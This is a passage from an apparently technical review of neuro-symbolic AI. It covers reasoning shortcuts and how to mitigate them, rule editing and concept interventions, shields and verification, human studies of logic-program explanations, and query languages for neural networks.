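In a standard network, an image without a concept label affects training only through the rules, so training does not discourage a wrong concept that satisfies them. With prototypes, the correction for every image also depends on which labelled examples it resembles. Andolfi and Giunchiglia illustrate this with a picture of a dog and rules about which animals are mammals, birds or fish. In a standard network, the corrections for "dog", "cat", "duck" and "shark" are about the same size. With prototypes, they are about 2.0 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat", 0.25 for "duck" and almost zero for "shark".

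One labelled example per concept raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 4% to 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd, where the training data cover only some pairs of digits. On Kand-Logic, a task about patterns of coloured shapes, concept F1 rose from 25% to 94%.

The method assumes that images of the same concept have similar codes, well separated from those of other concepts. If this holds, labelling one example per concept removes as many shortcuts as labelling every image. Handwritten digits and simple shapes fit the assumption better than street scenes do. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also report significantly better concepts on BDD-OIA, but Marconato and colleagues' overview lists both prototypes and full concept labels as failing to prevent all shortcuts on that dataset.

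### More rules, and rules that a network can evade

In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) change how the rules influence training. They store the rules in a matrix and tie each logical statement to its own network output, so that when a rule is violated, training corrects the outputs responsible. They tested the method on MNIST-Half, where the training data contain only the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. These sums determine the digits 0 and 1 but allow two shortcuts for 2, 3 and 4. The table shows the share of digits classified correctly as Takemura and Inoue added more sums. It also shows results for NeurASP, the answer set system, which was given the same rules written out in full.

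| Training sums | Matrix method | NeurASP |
|---|---|---|
| The original four | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Also 0 + 2 | 68.3% | 97.4% |
| Also 0 + 2 and 0 + 3 | 80.1% | 91.7% |
| Also 0 + 2 and 0 + 4 | 81.8% | 99.4% |
| Also 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 | 99.5% | 99.3% |

Both shortcuts misclassify every 2, 3 and 4. About 41% of the test images show a 0 or a 1, so 41.1% is the expected score for a system that had learned a shortcut. The matrix method therefore didn't avoid shortcuts when the rules allowed them.

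The sum 0 + 2 = 2 fixes every remaining digit, so errors in the later rows come from incomplete learning rather than ambiguous rules. NeurASP did as well or better in four of the five versions. DeepProbLog scored 0.2% in all five, including those without shortcuts, which suggests that its training failed for some other reason.

The matrix method did better on a rule that a network can satisfy without learning anything. Takemura and Inoue removed the labels from all images of a 6 and supplied the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. A network can satisfy this rule by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9. DeepProbLog, NeurASP and the semantic loss mostly did this and recognised none of the 6s. The matrix method recognised 92.3% of them, and DeepStochLog, an earlier system based on probabilistic grammars, recognised 97.7%. When 9 was the missing digit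 instead, the matrix method recognised 65.6% and DeepStochLog 96.2%.

### Systems that signal doubt

If a shortcut can't be removed, a system can at least be uncertain about the affected concepts. Ordinary neuro-symbolic systems tend to be confident even when their concepts are wrong, partly because many of them treat concepts as independent given the image.

Suppose the task is to tell whether two images show different bits, and the images show a 1 and a 0. The answer "different" fits both the correct assignment (1, 0) and the shortcut (0, 1). A system that can't tell which is right should give each a probability of 0.5. If it treats the bits as independent, it can express this uncertainty only by giving each image a 0.5 chance of being a 1. All four combinations then have probability 0.25, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), so "different" gets a probability of only 0.5. Training on the answers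 penalises this, which pushes the system towards confidence in one assignment, possibly the wrong one.

The bears method avoids the problem by training several concept extractors and encouraging them to learn different shortcuts. In the driving task, one extractor might treat pedestrians as red lights while another does the opposite. Their average is uncertain about these two concepts but confident about green lights, which both extractors recognise. Answers stay accurate because every extractor still leads to the right one. Marconato and colleagues report that five to ten extractors are enough in practice. A newer method, NeSyDM, needs only one. It uses a diffusion model that fills in the concepts step by step, so later concepts can depend on earlier ones. In experiments, NeSyDM's confidence matched its accuracy at least as well as it did for bears, and its concepts were at least as accurate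 on unfamiliar data.

Neither method identifies the right concept, but the uncertainty shows where labels are most needed. Asking people to label the most uncertain concepts first reduces the number of labels needed to correct a shortcut.

### Pretrained models as concept extractors

Another way to avoid learning concepts from final answers is to take them from a model that already has them. Developers can prompt a vision-language model, trained on huge numbers of captioned images, to label whether a picture shows a pedestrian. Marconato and colleagues think such training may prevent some shortcuts, because a model has to distinguish basic colours and shapes to match so many captions with their images.

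The test results they cite are less encouraging. Debole and colleagues (2025) and Wüst and colleagues (2025) found that these models can fail to identify even basic visual concepts, so using them to label training data may introduce many errors. Stein and colleagues (2025) found a problem similar to reasoning shortcuts in models prompted to produce both the concepts and a program that uses them. The models sometimes invented symbols that didn't correspond to anything in the input but still led to accurate answers. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but the remaining ones are just as hard to detect from final answers. If a pretrained model labels a pedestrian as a red light, the car still stops, so the error can be found only by checking the concept itself.

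## What can a user change in these systems, and does the change work?

A user of a neuro-symbolic system can impose a rule, edit it later, correct a concept that the network got wrong, or correct the reasons behind an answer. All of these changes rely on the system's named concepts, so they can fail if those concepts are wrong. For example, a self-driving car that confuses pedestrians with red lights may drive well while its rules tell it to stop for both, but make mistakes once someone changes one of those rules.

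### Imposing a rule

DeepProbLog applies its rules to every prediction. The probability of an answer y for an image x comes from the combinations of concepts c that fit the answer:

p(y | x) = (1/Z) Σ<sub>c</sub> 1[c and y satisfy the rules] p(c | x)

The bracket is 1 if the rules allow the combination and 0 otherwise, and Z makes the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. An answer that the rules forbid for every combination of concepts therefore has a probability of exactly zero. For example, in the dashcam task BDD-OIA, a system predicts several actions at once, and one rule forbids moving forward when the car must stop. DeepProbLog can never answer "stop and move forward", even for an image unlike any in its training data.

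The semantic loss puts the same sum into a penalty. In the version that Marconato and colleagues describe in their overview of reasoning shortcuts, a network predicts both the concepts and the answer, and training adds the following term to the ordinary loss:

SL = −log Σ<sub>c</sub> 1[c and y satisfy the rules] p(c | x)

Here y is the correct answer. In the earlier dashcam example, where the network is fairly sure of a red light, the concepts fit "stop" with probability 0.92 and "go" with probability 0.08. The penalty is 0.08 if the correct answer is "stop" and 2.5 if it is "go", so when the correct answer is "go", training pushes the network away from detecting a red light.

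After training, the network makes predictions without using the rules. This saves memory and makes predictions fast, but predictions on new images may break the rules. For example, the network could still output "red light" and "go" together. Its output is certain to satisfy the rules only where the penalty is exactly zero, and the penalty may be zero on the training images but not on new ones.

DeepProbLog's guarantee can also appear to fail when it holds. If a red light and a pedestrian each have a probability of 0.4, the most probable combination is neither, at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The other three combinations, all of which require stopping, add up to 0.64, so the answer is "stop". A user who sees only the more likely value of each concept would read "no red light, no pedestrian, stop".

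A more serious limit is that the guarantee covers the outputs named "red light" and "pedestrian", not what is actually on the road. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) used DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA because it was the only one of the paper's three methods that guaranteed compliance. The table gives F1 scores, including those of a concept bottleneck model without rules.

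| System | Answers | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepProbLog, encouraged to use all its concepts | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| DeepProbLog with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 70.8 | 62.1 |

The guarantee did not reduce accuracy compared with the concept bottleneck model. But DeepProbLog's predictions followed the traffic rules just as strictly whether its concept score was 39 or 60. For some actions, the version without concept labels assigned the same combination of concepts to every training scene, regardless of its contents.

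### Editing a rule

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues give an example of how editing a rule can be dangerous. A car learns to stop for red lights and pedestrians, and its developers reuse the concept extractor in an ambulance. Without any further training, they add a one-line rule that lets the ambulance pass a red light in an emergency as long as no pedestrian is on the road.

The table shows what the ambulance does in an emergency if the extractor has learned one of two shortcuts. In the first, the extractor swaps the two concepts. In the second, it reports a red light whenever it detects a red light or a pedestrian, and never reports a pedestrian.

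| On the road | Right action | Concepts swapped | Everything is a "red light" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Go | Stop | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | **Go** | **Go** |
| Both | Stop | Stop | **Go** |

With either extractor, the vehicle acts correctly under the original rule but drives at a pedestrian under the new one. The inference layer applies the edit exactly as written, so the ambulance still follows its rules.

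Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, measured the effect of changing the rules, using computer-generated traffic scenes. They trained five systems on the ordinary traffic rules and tested them on 1,000 scenes under the ambulance rules. The answer scores are F1 averages over four possible actions, and the concept scores are F1 averages over 21 concepts.

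| System | Concepts | Answers, ordinary rules | Answers, ambulance rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 49% | 80% | 62% |
| Logic Tensor Network | 46% | 82% | 72% |
| Concept bottleneck model | 61% | 60% | 45% |
| End-to-end network | 44% | 93% | 47% |
| Network on top of CLIP | 43% | 90% | 81% |

The two systems with written rules lost 18 and 10 points, while the end-to-end network lost 46, which supports the claim that rules make a system easier to adapt. However, the best result under the ambulance rules came from a network with no written rules. That network used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, while DeepProbLog and the Logic Tensor Network used an older image network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rules. The last three systems also have no written rule that a user could replace, so their scores measure how well they perform when the task changes,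 not whether an edit works.

Edits work when the system has learned the right concepts. VAEL could switch from addition to multiplication because it had learned the digits. But when Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained three systems on the sums of three pairs of digits, all three had an F1 score of 0% for the digits. One of them, trained with the semantic loss, still scored 99.5% on the sums. If someone replaced the plus sign in such a system with a multiplication sign, it would multiply the wrong digits. Training on sums and products together raised the digit scores to at least 98%, but this requires developers to know in advance which rule they will want later.

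A network trained with the semantic loss can't be edited this way, because its rules are used only during training. Adding a rule requires more training.

### Adding tasks over time

A system may also have to learn new tasks once it is in use. Neural networks tend to forget old tasks when they train on new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues tested whether written rules help. They split MNIST addition into nine tasks, starting with the sums 0 and 1 and ending with 16 and 17, so that small digits gradually disappeared from the training data.

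Rules alone did not prevent forgetting. After the last task, DeepProbLog got 7% of all sums right and a concept bottleneck model got 12%. The researchers then let both systems store 1,000 old examples and replay them during later training, using a method called DER. DeepProbLog's accuracy rose to 68%, but the concept bottleneck model's rose only to 19%, even though it also had digit labels for 10% of the examples. Both systems score about 96% when they train on all the sums at once. The researchers explain that the concept bottleneck model forgets both how to recognise digits and how to add, whereas DeepProbLog can't forget addition because it is given as a rule.

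That experiment had no reasoning shortcuts. In two others that did, DeepProbLog with DER but without concept labels got only about 10% and 25% of answers right on new combinations of familiar digits or objects. Labelling some concepts barely helped, because the network learned them correctly for one task and lost them in the next.

The remedy, COOL, stores the concept probabilities along with each old example and penalises the network for moving away from them. It improved accuracy on new combinations by about 40 points for digits and 60 for objects. Labelling 1% of the training examples, about 30 per task for the digits and 12 for the objects, was enough for a large improvement. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues also prove a bound that helps explain the improvement. If the old network did well on the old tasks and the new network's concepts stay close to the old ones, the new network will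 also do well on those tasks, whatever the rules are. The initial concepts have to be right, though, because COOL would preserve wrong ones just as well.

### Correcting a concept

In 2020, Koh and colleagues promoted concept interventions, in which a user corrects the concepts a model predicts, as an advantage of concept bottleneck models. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) reports that later studies confirmed these corrections can make models much more accurate, even when the concepts to correct are picked at random. Methods for choosing the most useful concepts to correct can improve accuracy further.

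A correction works reliably only if the rest of the system uses the concept the way the expert understands it. When the car with swapped concepts faces a pedestrian, it reports a red light and no pedestrian, and it stops. If an expert notices that there is no red light and corrects only that value, both concepts are marked absent and the car drives on toward the pedestrian. The car stops again only if the expert also corrects "pedestrian".

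If the system has learned its own rules, even correcting every concept can make its answers worse. In the odd-or-even experiment by Bortolotti and colleagues, the concept bottleneck model answered well with its own wrong digits but did little better than chance when given the correct ones, because it had learned a rule that fit the wrong digits.

### When extra information leaks past the concepts

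Concept labels make such mismatches less likely, but a list of labelled concepts is rarely complete. Two bird species may differ in a detail that nobody thought to label. Many newer models therefore let extra information from the image reach the final layer. One popular type, the concept embedding model, represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single value. These numbers depend on the image, so they can carry information beyond whether the concept is present, which researchers call leakage.

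Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared such models on photographs of 200 bird species and 50 kinds of animal, using either all the labelled concepts or a random selection of them. The table shows accuracy without corrections. MixCEM is their own model.

| Task | End-to-end network | Concept bottleneck model | Concept embedding model | MixCEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, all 112 concepts | 71.2% | 71.0% | 76.7% | 76.5% |
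| Birds, a quarter of the concepts | 71.4% | 56.5% | 74.4% | 74.5% |
| Animals, all 85 concepts | 89.2% | 87.5% | 91.1% | 89.9% |
| Animals, a tenth of the concepts | 89.3% | 76.3% | 90.1% | 88.7% |

With few concepts, the plain bottleneck model lost 11 to 15 points, while the embedding model lost at most about 2. Leakage therefore helps on ordinary images.

Correcting concepts may not restore an embedding model's accuracy when the images change. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added random black and white specks to the test images and then corrected the concepts step by step. Once every concept was correct, the plain bottleneck model was as accurate on speckled images as on clean ones, because its final layer receives only the corrected values. The embedding model remained much less accurate on speckled images than on clean ones. Correcting a concept in that model selects the "present"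 or "absent" version of its list of numbers, but the network computes both versions from the speckled image, so the specks still affect what the final layer receives. The researchers call this leakage poisoning.

One proposed minimum standard for corrections applies after an expert has corrected some concepts. The model should then be at least as accurate as the best possible guess from those concepts alone, without the image.

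MixCEM gives each concept a fixed list of numbers g, which is the same for all images, and adds an image-specific part r(x) whose size depends on how certain the network is:

c = g + (1 − H(p)) r(x)

Here p is the predicted probability of the concept and H is its entropy, a measure of uncertainty that runs from 0 to 1. If p is 0.99, 92% of the image-specific part remains. If p is 0.9, 53% remains, and if p is 0.5, none does. Networks tend to be less certain about unfamiliar images, so less of the image-specific part reaches the final layer when it is likely to be misleading. Training also removes this part at random, so the final layer learns to predict without it.

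With corrections on speckled images, MixCEM improved on the embedding model's accuracy by up to about 48%, with the largest gain in the test with a tenth of the animal concepts. It was the only model allowing leakage that usually met the minimum standard. It fell short on one dataset of everyday objects and, briefly, on one of celebrity faces. The researchers attribute both failures to unreliable concept labels.

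MixCEM still needs corrections, however. With a quarter of the bird concepts and specks on 5% of the pixels, it scored 30% before anyone intervened, compared with 24% for the embedding model. Both scored about 74% on clean images. MixCEM also can't help if an image is so damaged that the expert can't recognise the concept either. Because it relies on uncertainty, it lets everything through when the network is confidently wrong.

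The corrections in these experiments came from the datasets' labels. A radiologist or driver correcting the system would sometimes make mistakes, and would have to decide which of a hundred concepts to check.

### Correcting the reasons

A system can also recognise every concept correctly but rely on the wrong ones. Suppose the task is to find pictures that contain a large cube and a large cylinder, and the large cube is grey in all the training examples. A system that learns its own rules may learn to look for a grey cube. It will then fail when the large cube is blue, and correcting its concepts won't help, because it already recognises the cube as blue.

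The named concepts let the user describe this mistake. If an explanation lists "grey" among the reasons, the user can reply that colour should not count, and further training can then penalise the system for relying on colour. This feedback should change all later answers, whereas a concept intervention affects only one. With an end-to-end network, the user could only mark pixels, and the same pixels show both the cube's colour and its shape.

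According to Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues, Stammer and colleagues (2021) studied such errors in neuro-symbolic systems and proposed fixing them by adding knowledge, but this approach assumes good concepts. If the concepts are wrong, feedback can make the system worse. For example, a user might see a picture with no red light and tell the car with swapped concepts that "red light" was not a reason to stop. The system would then learn to pay less attention to pedestrians.

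A model's design can also reduce its reliance on the wrong reasons. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained models on bird photographs in which the background indicated the species, then tested them on photographs without this link. When every concept in an incomplete list was corrected, MixCEM beat the strongest earlier embedding model by more than 10 points. Part of each concept's representation in MixCEM is the same for every image, so that part can't carry information about the background.

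### Filtering actions with a shield

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Mättas and colleagues describe shields as filters that block forbidden actions while the agent is running. Suppose a driving agent would accelerate with probability 0.7 and brake with probability 0.3, and a rule forbids accelerating towards a pedestrian. If the shield detects a pedestrian, it removes "accelerate" and the agent brakes. A user can add or change such a rule without retraining the agent or understanding how the agent works.

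A shield needs its own information about the scene, which often comes from a neural network. If that network gives a pedestrian a probability of 0.4 and the shield acts only above 0.5, the agent can accelerate. Lowering the threshold below 0.4 would prevent this but cause more needless braking. If the network has swapped the concepts "pedestrian" and "red light", no threshold helps, because the shield would block acceleration at red lights and allow it in front of pedestrians.

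### Proving that a network obeys a rule

A shield checks one action at a time, while verification is an attempt to prove in advance that a network will never break a rule. Engineers write the rule as a formula, translate the network's calculations into another formula, and run a program that searches for an input on which the two conflict. If the program proves that no such input exists, the network obeys the rule on every input the proof covers, including untested ones.

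Verification works well for rules about numbers, such as limits on how much the output may change when the input changes slightly. A rule about pedestrians is harder to write because nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. Neuro-symbolic verification uses a second neural network, the concept network, as the definition. The rule then requires the driving network to output "stop" for every image that the concept network labels "pedestrian". The verifier translates both networks into formulas and checks them together against the rule.

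Such a proof is only as reliable as the concept network, as Marconato and colleagues point out in their overview. If that network misses pedestrians in dark clothing, the proof doesn't cover them. A concept network that never outputs "pedestrian" would let every driving network pass.

A failed proof can be more informative than a successful one. Suppose an ambulance correctly stops for pedestrians and passes red lights in an emergency, but the concept network mistakes red lights for pedestrians and pedestrians for red lights. The program will report a violation and produce an image in which the ambulance fails to stop for a "pedestrian". If the image is recognisable, an engineer can see that it shows a red light and that the concept is wrong. A successful proof produces no such image, so the engineer has to test the concept network separately, on labelled pictures of real pedestrians.

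## Do people understand logical explanations?

To correct a concept or edit a rule, a user has to understand what the system is doing. An explanation can be correct without helping a user understand the system. For example, a list of 10,000 proofs may match a system's computation exactly and still be useless to a reader. Researchers therefore have to test whether people understand an explanation. Much of this research comes from inductive logic programming, a field in which computers learn logic programs from examples.

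*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) defines a program's comprehensibility as the average accuracy of people who study it briefly and then apply it to new cases without looking at it again. The idea comes from reading tests for schoolchildren. The title refers to a standard that the AI researcher Donald Michie set in 1988. An "ultra-strong" learner has to teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than they would by studying the training examples alone.

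### Students reading logic programs

In the first experiment, 78 cognitive science students who had taken a Prolog course answered seven questions about each of four programs. Each program defined a family relation under the meaningless name `p`. In one of them, `p` meant "grandparent" and `p1` meant "parent". It had three rules: a father is a `p1` of his child, a mother is a `p1` of her child, and a `p1` of someone's `p1` is that person's `p`. Some students saw `q1` and `q2` instead of `father` and `mother`, and their programs were harder to understand. Students who worked out what `p` meant scored higher. For "grandparent", they answered an average of 6.6 of the 7 questions correctly, compared with 5.0 for those who gave a wrong meaning.

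The hardest relation was "ancestor", whose definition refers to itself, as that of `is_bigger` does in the program about animals. Although the class had studied Prolog, only 32 of the 78 students correctly named the relation that the four-line program defined. The 39 who gave a wrong name averaged 3.1 correct answers.

The second experiment tested Michie's standard with 43 students. The relation had the same structure as "grandparent", but Muggleton and colleagues disguised it as a problem in made-up chemistry. Twenty-two students first tried to work out the rule from examples, and only one succeeded. The 21 who failed averaged 1.76 out of 7 on the test. After they saw the rules that a program called Metagol had learned, their average rose to 5.24, a gain of about 1.7 standard deviations. Students who saw the rules from the start averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different.

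The effect is large, but part of it may come from students becoming more willing to answer. Five of the seven questions were yes-or-no, so guessing on those alone would earn 2.5 points on average. The average score of 1.76 therefore suggests that many students chose not to guess. The experiment also compared showing students rules with showing them no explanation, and it involved no neural network.

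### When a correct explanation made players worse

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, 2020) tested whether learned rules could teach people to play a game. They began with noughts and crosses, but explanations had no consistent effect in three groups of participants. Many adults already played well, and the amount of information overwhelmed the schoolchildren.

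They then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, which has a different-looking board but exactly corresponding moves and wins. Players take turns claiming one of nine territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online, all with middling scores on a first test. During training, everyone saw which moves were right. Half also received explanations based on the learned rules, with text and highlighted boards. In the table, a "pair" is two of a player's marks in a line whose third space is empty.

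| Win possible in | Learned rule | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One move | Make the winning move | No significant effect |
| Two moves | Make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent none | Better play (p = 0.028) |
| Three moves | Make one pair, so that you can win in two moves once your opponent has blocked it | Worse play (p = 0.005) |

The p-values measure how surprising the differences would be if explanations had no effect, not how large the differences were. The evidence is stronger for harm than for benefit. A standard correction for testing three kinds of position lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and only the harmful effect meets it.

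The rule for three moves is correct, so the harm can't come from an error in the explanation. Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation helps only within a "cognitive window" with two limits. First, applying the rule must take less mental effort than solving the problem directly. The rule for one move fails this condition because following it just means looking for a winning move. The rule for two moves is a shortcut because counting pairs is easier than working through the opponent's replies.

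The second limit is on the number of programs a learner would have to search through to find the right one. They estimate this number as

m<sup>n</sup> × p<sup>(1+j)n</sup>

where n is the number of rules in the program, m the number of rule templates, p the number of basic relations and j the largest number of conditions in a rule. In the Island Game, m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so each additional rule multiplies the number by 32. Two rules give 1,024 possible programs, four give about a million, and the seven needed for a three-move win give about 34 billion.

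Ai and colleagues concluded from participants' written strategies that the online group could manage about two rules and a small group of students about four. These limits fit the results, but they come from the same experiment, so they still need testing on new data. The online players rarely described the strategy for two-move positions well, doing so in 2 of 37 answers after explanations and 1 of 33 without. The students did better, with 9 good answers out of 23 after explanations and 1 out of 9 without.

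If long explanations overwhelm people, teaching in smaller steps may help. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught beginners merge sort, a method that sorts a list by repeatedly merging shorter sorted lists. People who learned merging before sorting did better than those who learned sorting first. Explanations based on learned rules also helped people improve their sorting strategies.

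A more recent attempt to automate the explanations had less success. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) taught people to choose the most informative test for finding a fault in an electrical circuit. A computer learned the strategy as a logic program, and language models turned the program into plain English. Of the 144 people analysed, 62 received these explanations, 42 received short ones written by experts, and 40 received none. The groups' performance did not differ significantly on the circuit task or on two related tasks.

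The expert explanations did seem to help the 56 people who had done best on their first question. On circuits, they scored about one standard deviation higher with these explanations than without any. But this was an exploratory analysis of a subgroup, which is more likely to turn up a chance difference. Explanations by language models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same subgroup no advantage. Three language models, two of which had also written explanations, had rated such explanations above the handwritten templates from the earlier experiments, so their ratings were a poor guide to what people would learn. Newer models may write more useful explanations.

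### Longer rules and more concepts

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured which kinds of complexity slow readers down. They wrote rules by hand about which foods and medicines suit imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or said whether changing one fact would change the result. Of the 900 people recruited, 367 passed the practice questions and met the other inclusion criteria.

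Each additional line in the rules added about one second to the response time, while each newly defined concept added about six. People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out each time. This casts some doubt on the idea that breaking reasoning into named steps makes it easier to follow. Muggleton and colleagues found something similar with the helper relation `p1`, which shortened the "great-grandparent" program from eight rules to three but improved scores only in the hardest version of the test, where the effect was only marginally significant.

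The ranking of these effects is less certain. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier version of the work, additional lines caused the largest increases in response time.

Explanation length and new concepts had no significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because participants were told to put accuracy before speed. But people were slower and less accurate when judging whether changing a fact would change the result than when predicting a recommendation. Anyone who corrects a concept or edits a rule has to make the first kind of judgment.

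Users of a neuro-symbolic system for images also have to judge whether a concept is present. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) describes a test of this with 125 people. They marked which concepts they could see in photographs of scenes and guessed which of four labels an image classifier had chosen for each photograph. The explanations gave each concept a weight for each label. A comparison group saw ten example images per label instead.

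| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts recognised | Label predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

For the concept explanations, the last column gives the label that follows from the concepts people marked. Increasing the number of concepts from 8 to 32 more than doubled the time people needed but did not improve these predictions. Concepts also had little advantage over example images, which were much quicker to use.

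The paper recommends using fewer than 32 concepts. It bases this limit largely on people's stated preferences, since predictions were about equally accurate with 8, 16 and 32 concepts. When participants could choose between 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Concept bottleneck models for birds use 112 concepts, so an expert who wants to correct such a model needs help finding the ones that matter.

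In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), people who chose the more plausible of two rules showed no general preference for the shorter one, and on two of the four datasets they preferred the longer one. A long rule may seem better supported because it lists more reasons, even though it takes longer to apply.

### The missing comparison

No 2025 or 2026 experiment appears to test whether people understand a neuro-symbolic system better than an end-to-end network trained for the same task. The experiments on logic programs compare showing people learned rules with giving them no explanation or a differently worded one. The experiment with scene photographs comes closer, but its concepts and example images both explained an ordinary image classifier.

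Few researchers in the field test explanations on people. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, July 2026) reviews 273 studies that use symbolic methods to explain or constrain deep neural networks. It describes studies with human participants as "scarce", though its summary gives no percentage, and recommends such tests for high-stakes uses. Mättas and colleagues coded 152 neuro-symbolic papers by whether the evidence for each benefit was measured, formal, merely claimed or absent. Even a measured benefit may not have been tested on people, because researchers can use a computer to measure a rule's length or its agreement with the model.

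Studies that do involve people often ask for their opinions. The two students who read DRUM's rules judged whether the rules were true, but this doesn't show whether they understood the model or could predict its answers. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), 100 people rated explanations of single units in a neural network from 1 to 5, based on how well the listed concepts fitted the images.

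Researchers have tested understanding more directly for end-to-end networks. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which 1,150 people learned to predict an image classifier's decisions. Some saw explanations that highlighted the parts of an image that influenced the classifier's decision. As a control, others saw highlighting based only on which parts stand out visually. The control highlighting made people worse at predicting the decisions than no explanation did. The same method would work for neuro-symbolic systems, with rules and concepts in place of highlighting.

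### Readable names and unearned trust

A readable explanation can also mislead people if a reasoning shortcut has given a concept the wrong meaning. Suppose the car with swapped concepts stops for a pedestrian and gives "red light" as its reason. Someone who has read the rule can correctly say that a red light makes the car stop. They would get full marks on a comprehension test like the one for logic programs, which supplies the facts and asks what follows from them. But under the ambulance rule, they would expect the vehicle to stop for a pedestrian, and it would drive on. A test has to show people the road and ask what the vehicle will do to reveal this misunderstanding.

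Familiar names probably increase the risk of misplaced trust. They helped students understand the family programs, presumably because students already knew how fathers and mothers are related to their children. Readers also know what a pedestrian is, so they may assume that an output called "pedestrian" detects pedestrians, whether or not it does. They would have no reason to assume this about an output called "unit 17". Readers could therefore wrongly trust a clear rule about a mislearned concept more than an unexplained answer.

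The evidence for this argument is indirect. Marra and colleagues write that explanations should help people understand "when reliance is justified", but explanations can also encourage unjustified reliance. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bussone and colleagues in which very detailed explanations from systems that advise doctors increased trust but also led to over-reliance. In their work on merge sort, Ai and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied too heavily on a system even when its explanations were inaccurate. Neither result concerns concepts with misleading names.

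Users who see mostly correct answers may also assume that the concepts in the explanations are equally reliable, when they can be much less so. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* compares networks that recognise scenes, such as "bedroom", with simple classifiers trained on a network's internal numbers to recognise the concepts used to explain those scenes, such as "bed". On a measure of precision adjusted for how common each label is, the median was 37.5% for scenes and 7.6% for concepts.

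## How well can end-to-end networks be queried and steered?

An end-to-end network has no concepts named in advance, but people can still question it and change its behaviour. They can query its parameters like a database, look for concepts in its internal values, shift those values in a chosen direction, or give a language model instructions in English. Some of these methods take little compute and work on very large networks, so neuro-symbolic systems have to be compared with end-to-end networks that use them, not only with networks left as they are.

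### Querying the network as a function

People usually query a neural network only by supplying an input and reading the output, which is like looking up Anne's salary in a database of employees. A database user can also ask how many people earn less than Anne, or whether any two salaries are equal. *Query Languages for Neural Networks* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2025) studies declarative languages for asking these broader kinds of questions about neural networks.

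One of these languages treats the network as a black box, a function F from numbers to numbers. Its formulas can refer to F, do arithmetic, and use "for all" and "there exists" over all real numbers. For example, a network is robust around an input a if

for all x: if d(x, a) < ε, then |F(x) − F(a)| < δ

where d is a distance and ε and δ are small numbers that the user chooses. In words, a small change to the input never changes the output much.

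A tiny network that scores loan applications shows how such queries work. It has one input x, the applicant's income in tens of thousands, and two hidden neurons. Each neuron applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0:

F(x) = 0.5 × ReLU(x − 1) − 0.5 × ReLU(x − 3)

The score is 0 up to x = 1, climbs steadily to 1 at x = 3 and then stays there. Suppose the bank lends at a score of 0.9 or more. An applicant with x = 1.5 scores 0.25, so the bank refuses the loan. The applicant can then ask for the closest input that would have succeeded:

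F(x) ≥ 0.9, and for all y: if F(y) ≥ 0.9, then d(x, a) ≤ d(y, a)

With a = 1.5, the answer is x = 2.8, an income of 28,000. Grohe and colleagues write this query with "> 0.9", but that version has no answer. The output of a ReLU network is continuous, so any input that scores above 0.9 has a slightly closer neighbour that also does.

The loan query solves for an input, although the network only computes scores from inputs. So the relation between a network's inputs and outputs can be declarative even if nobody designed the network for it. Loan queries are more useful than image queries because each input has a meaning, such as income. Asking a digit classifier for an image of a 3 is likely to produce the kind of random noise that Pattichis and colleagues found.

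### Querying the weights

The other language treats the network as a white box, representing it as a graph of neurons with a weight on each connection. Formulas range over the neurons and can add up weights, much as an SQL query can add up a column of salaries in a database. A user can ask how many neurons the first layer has, or which of them barely affect the output for a given input.

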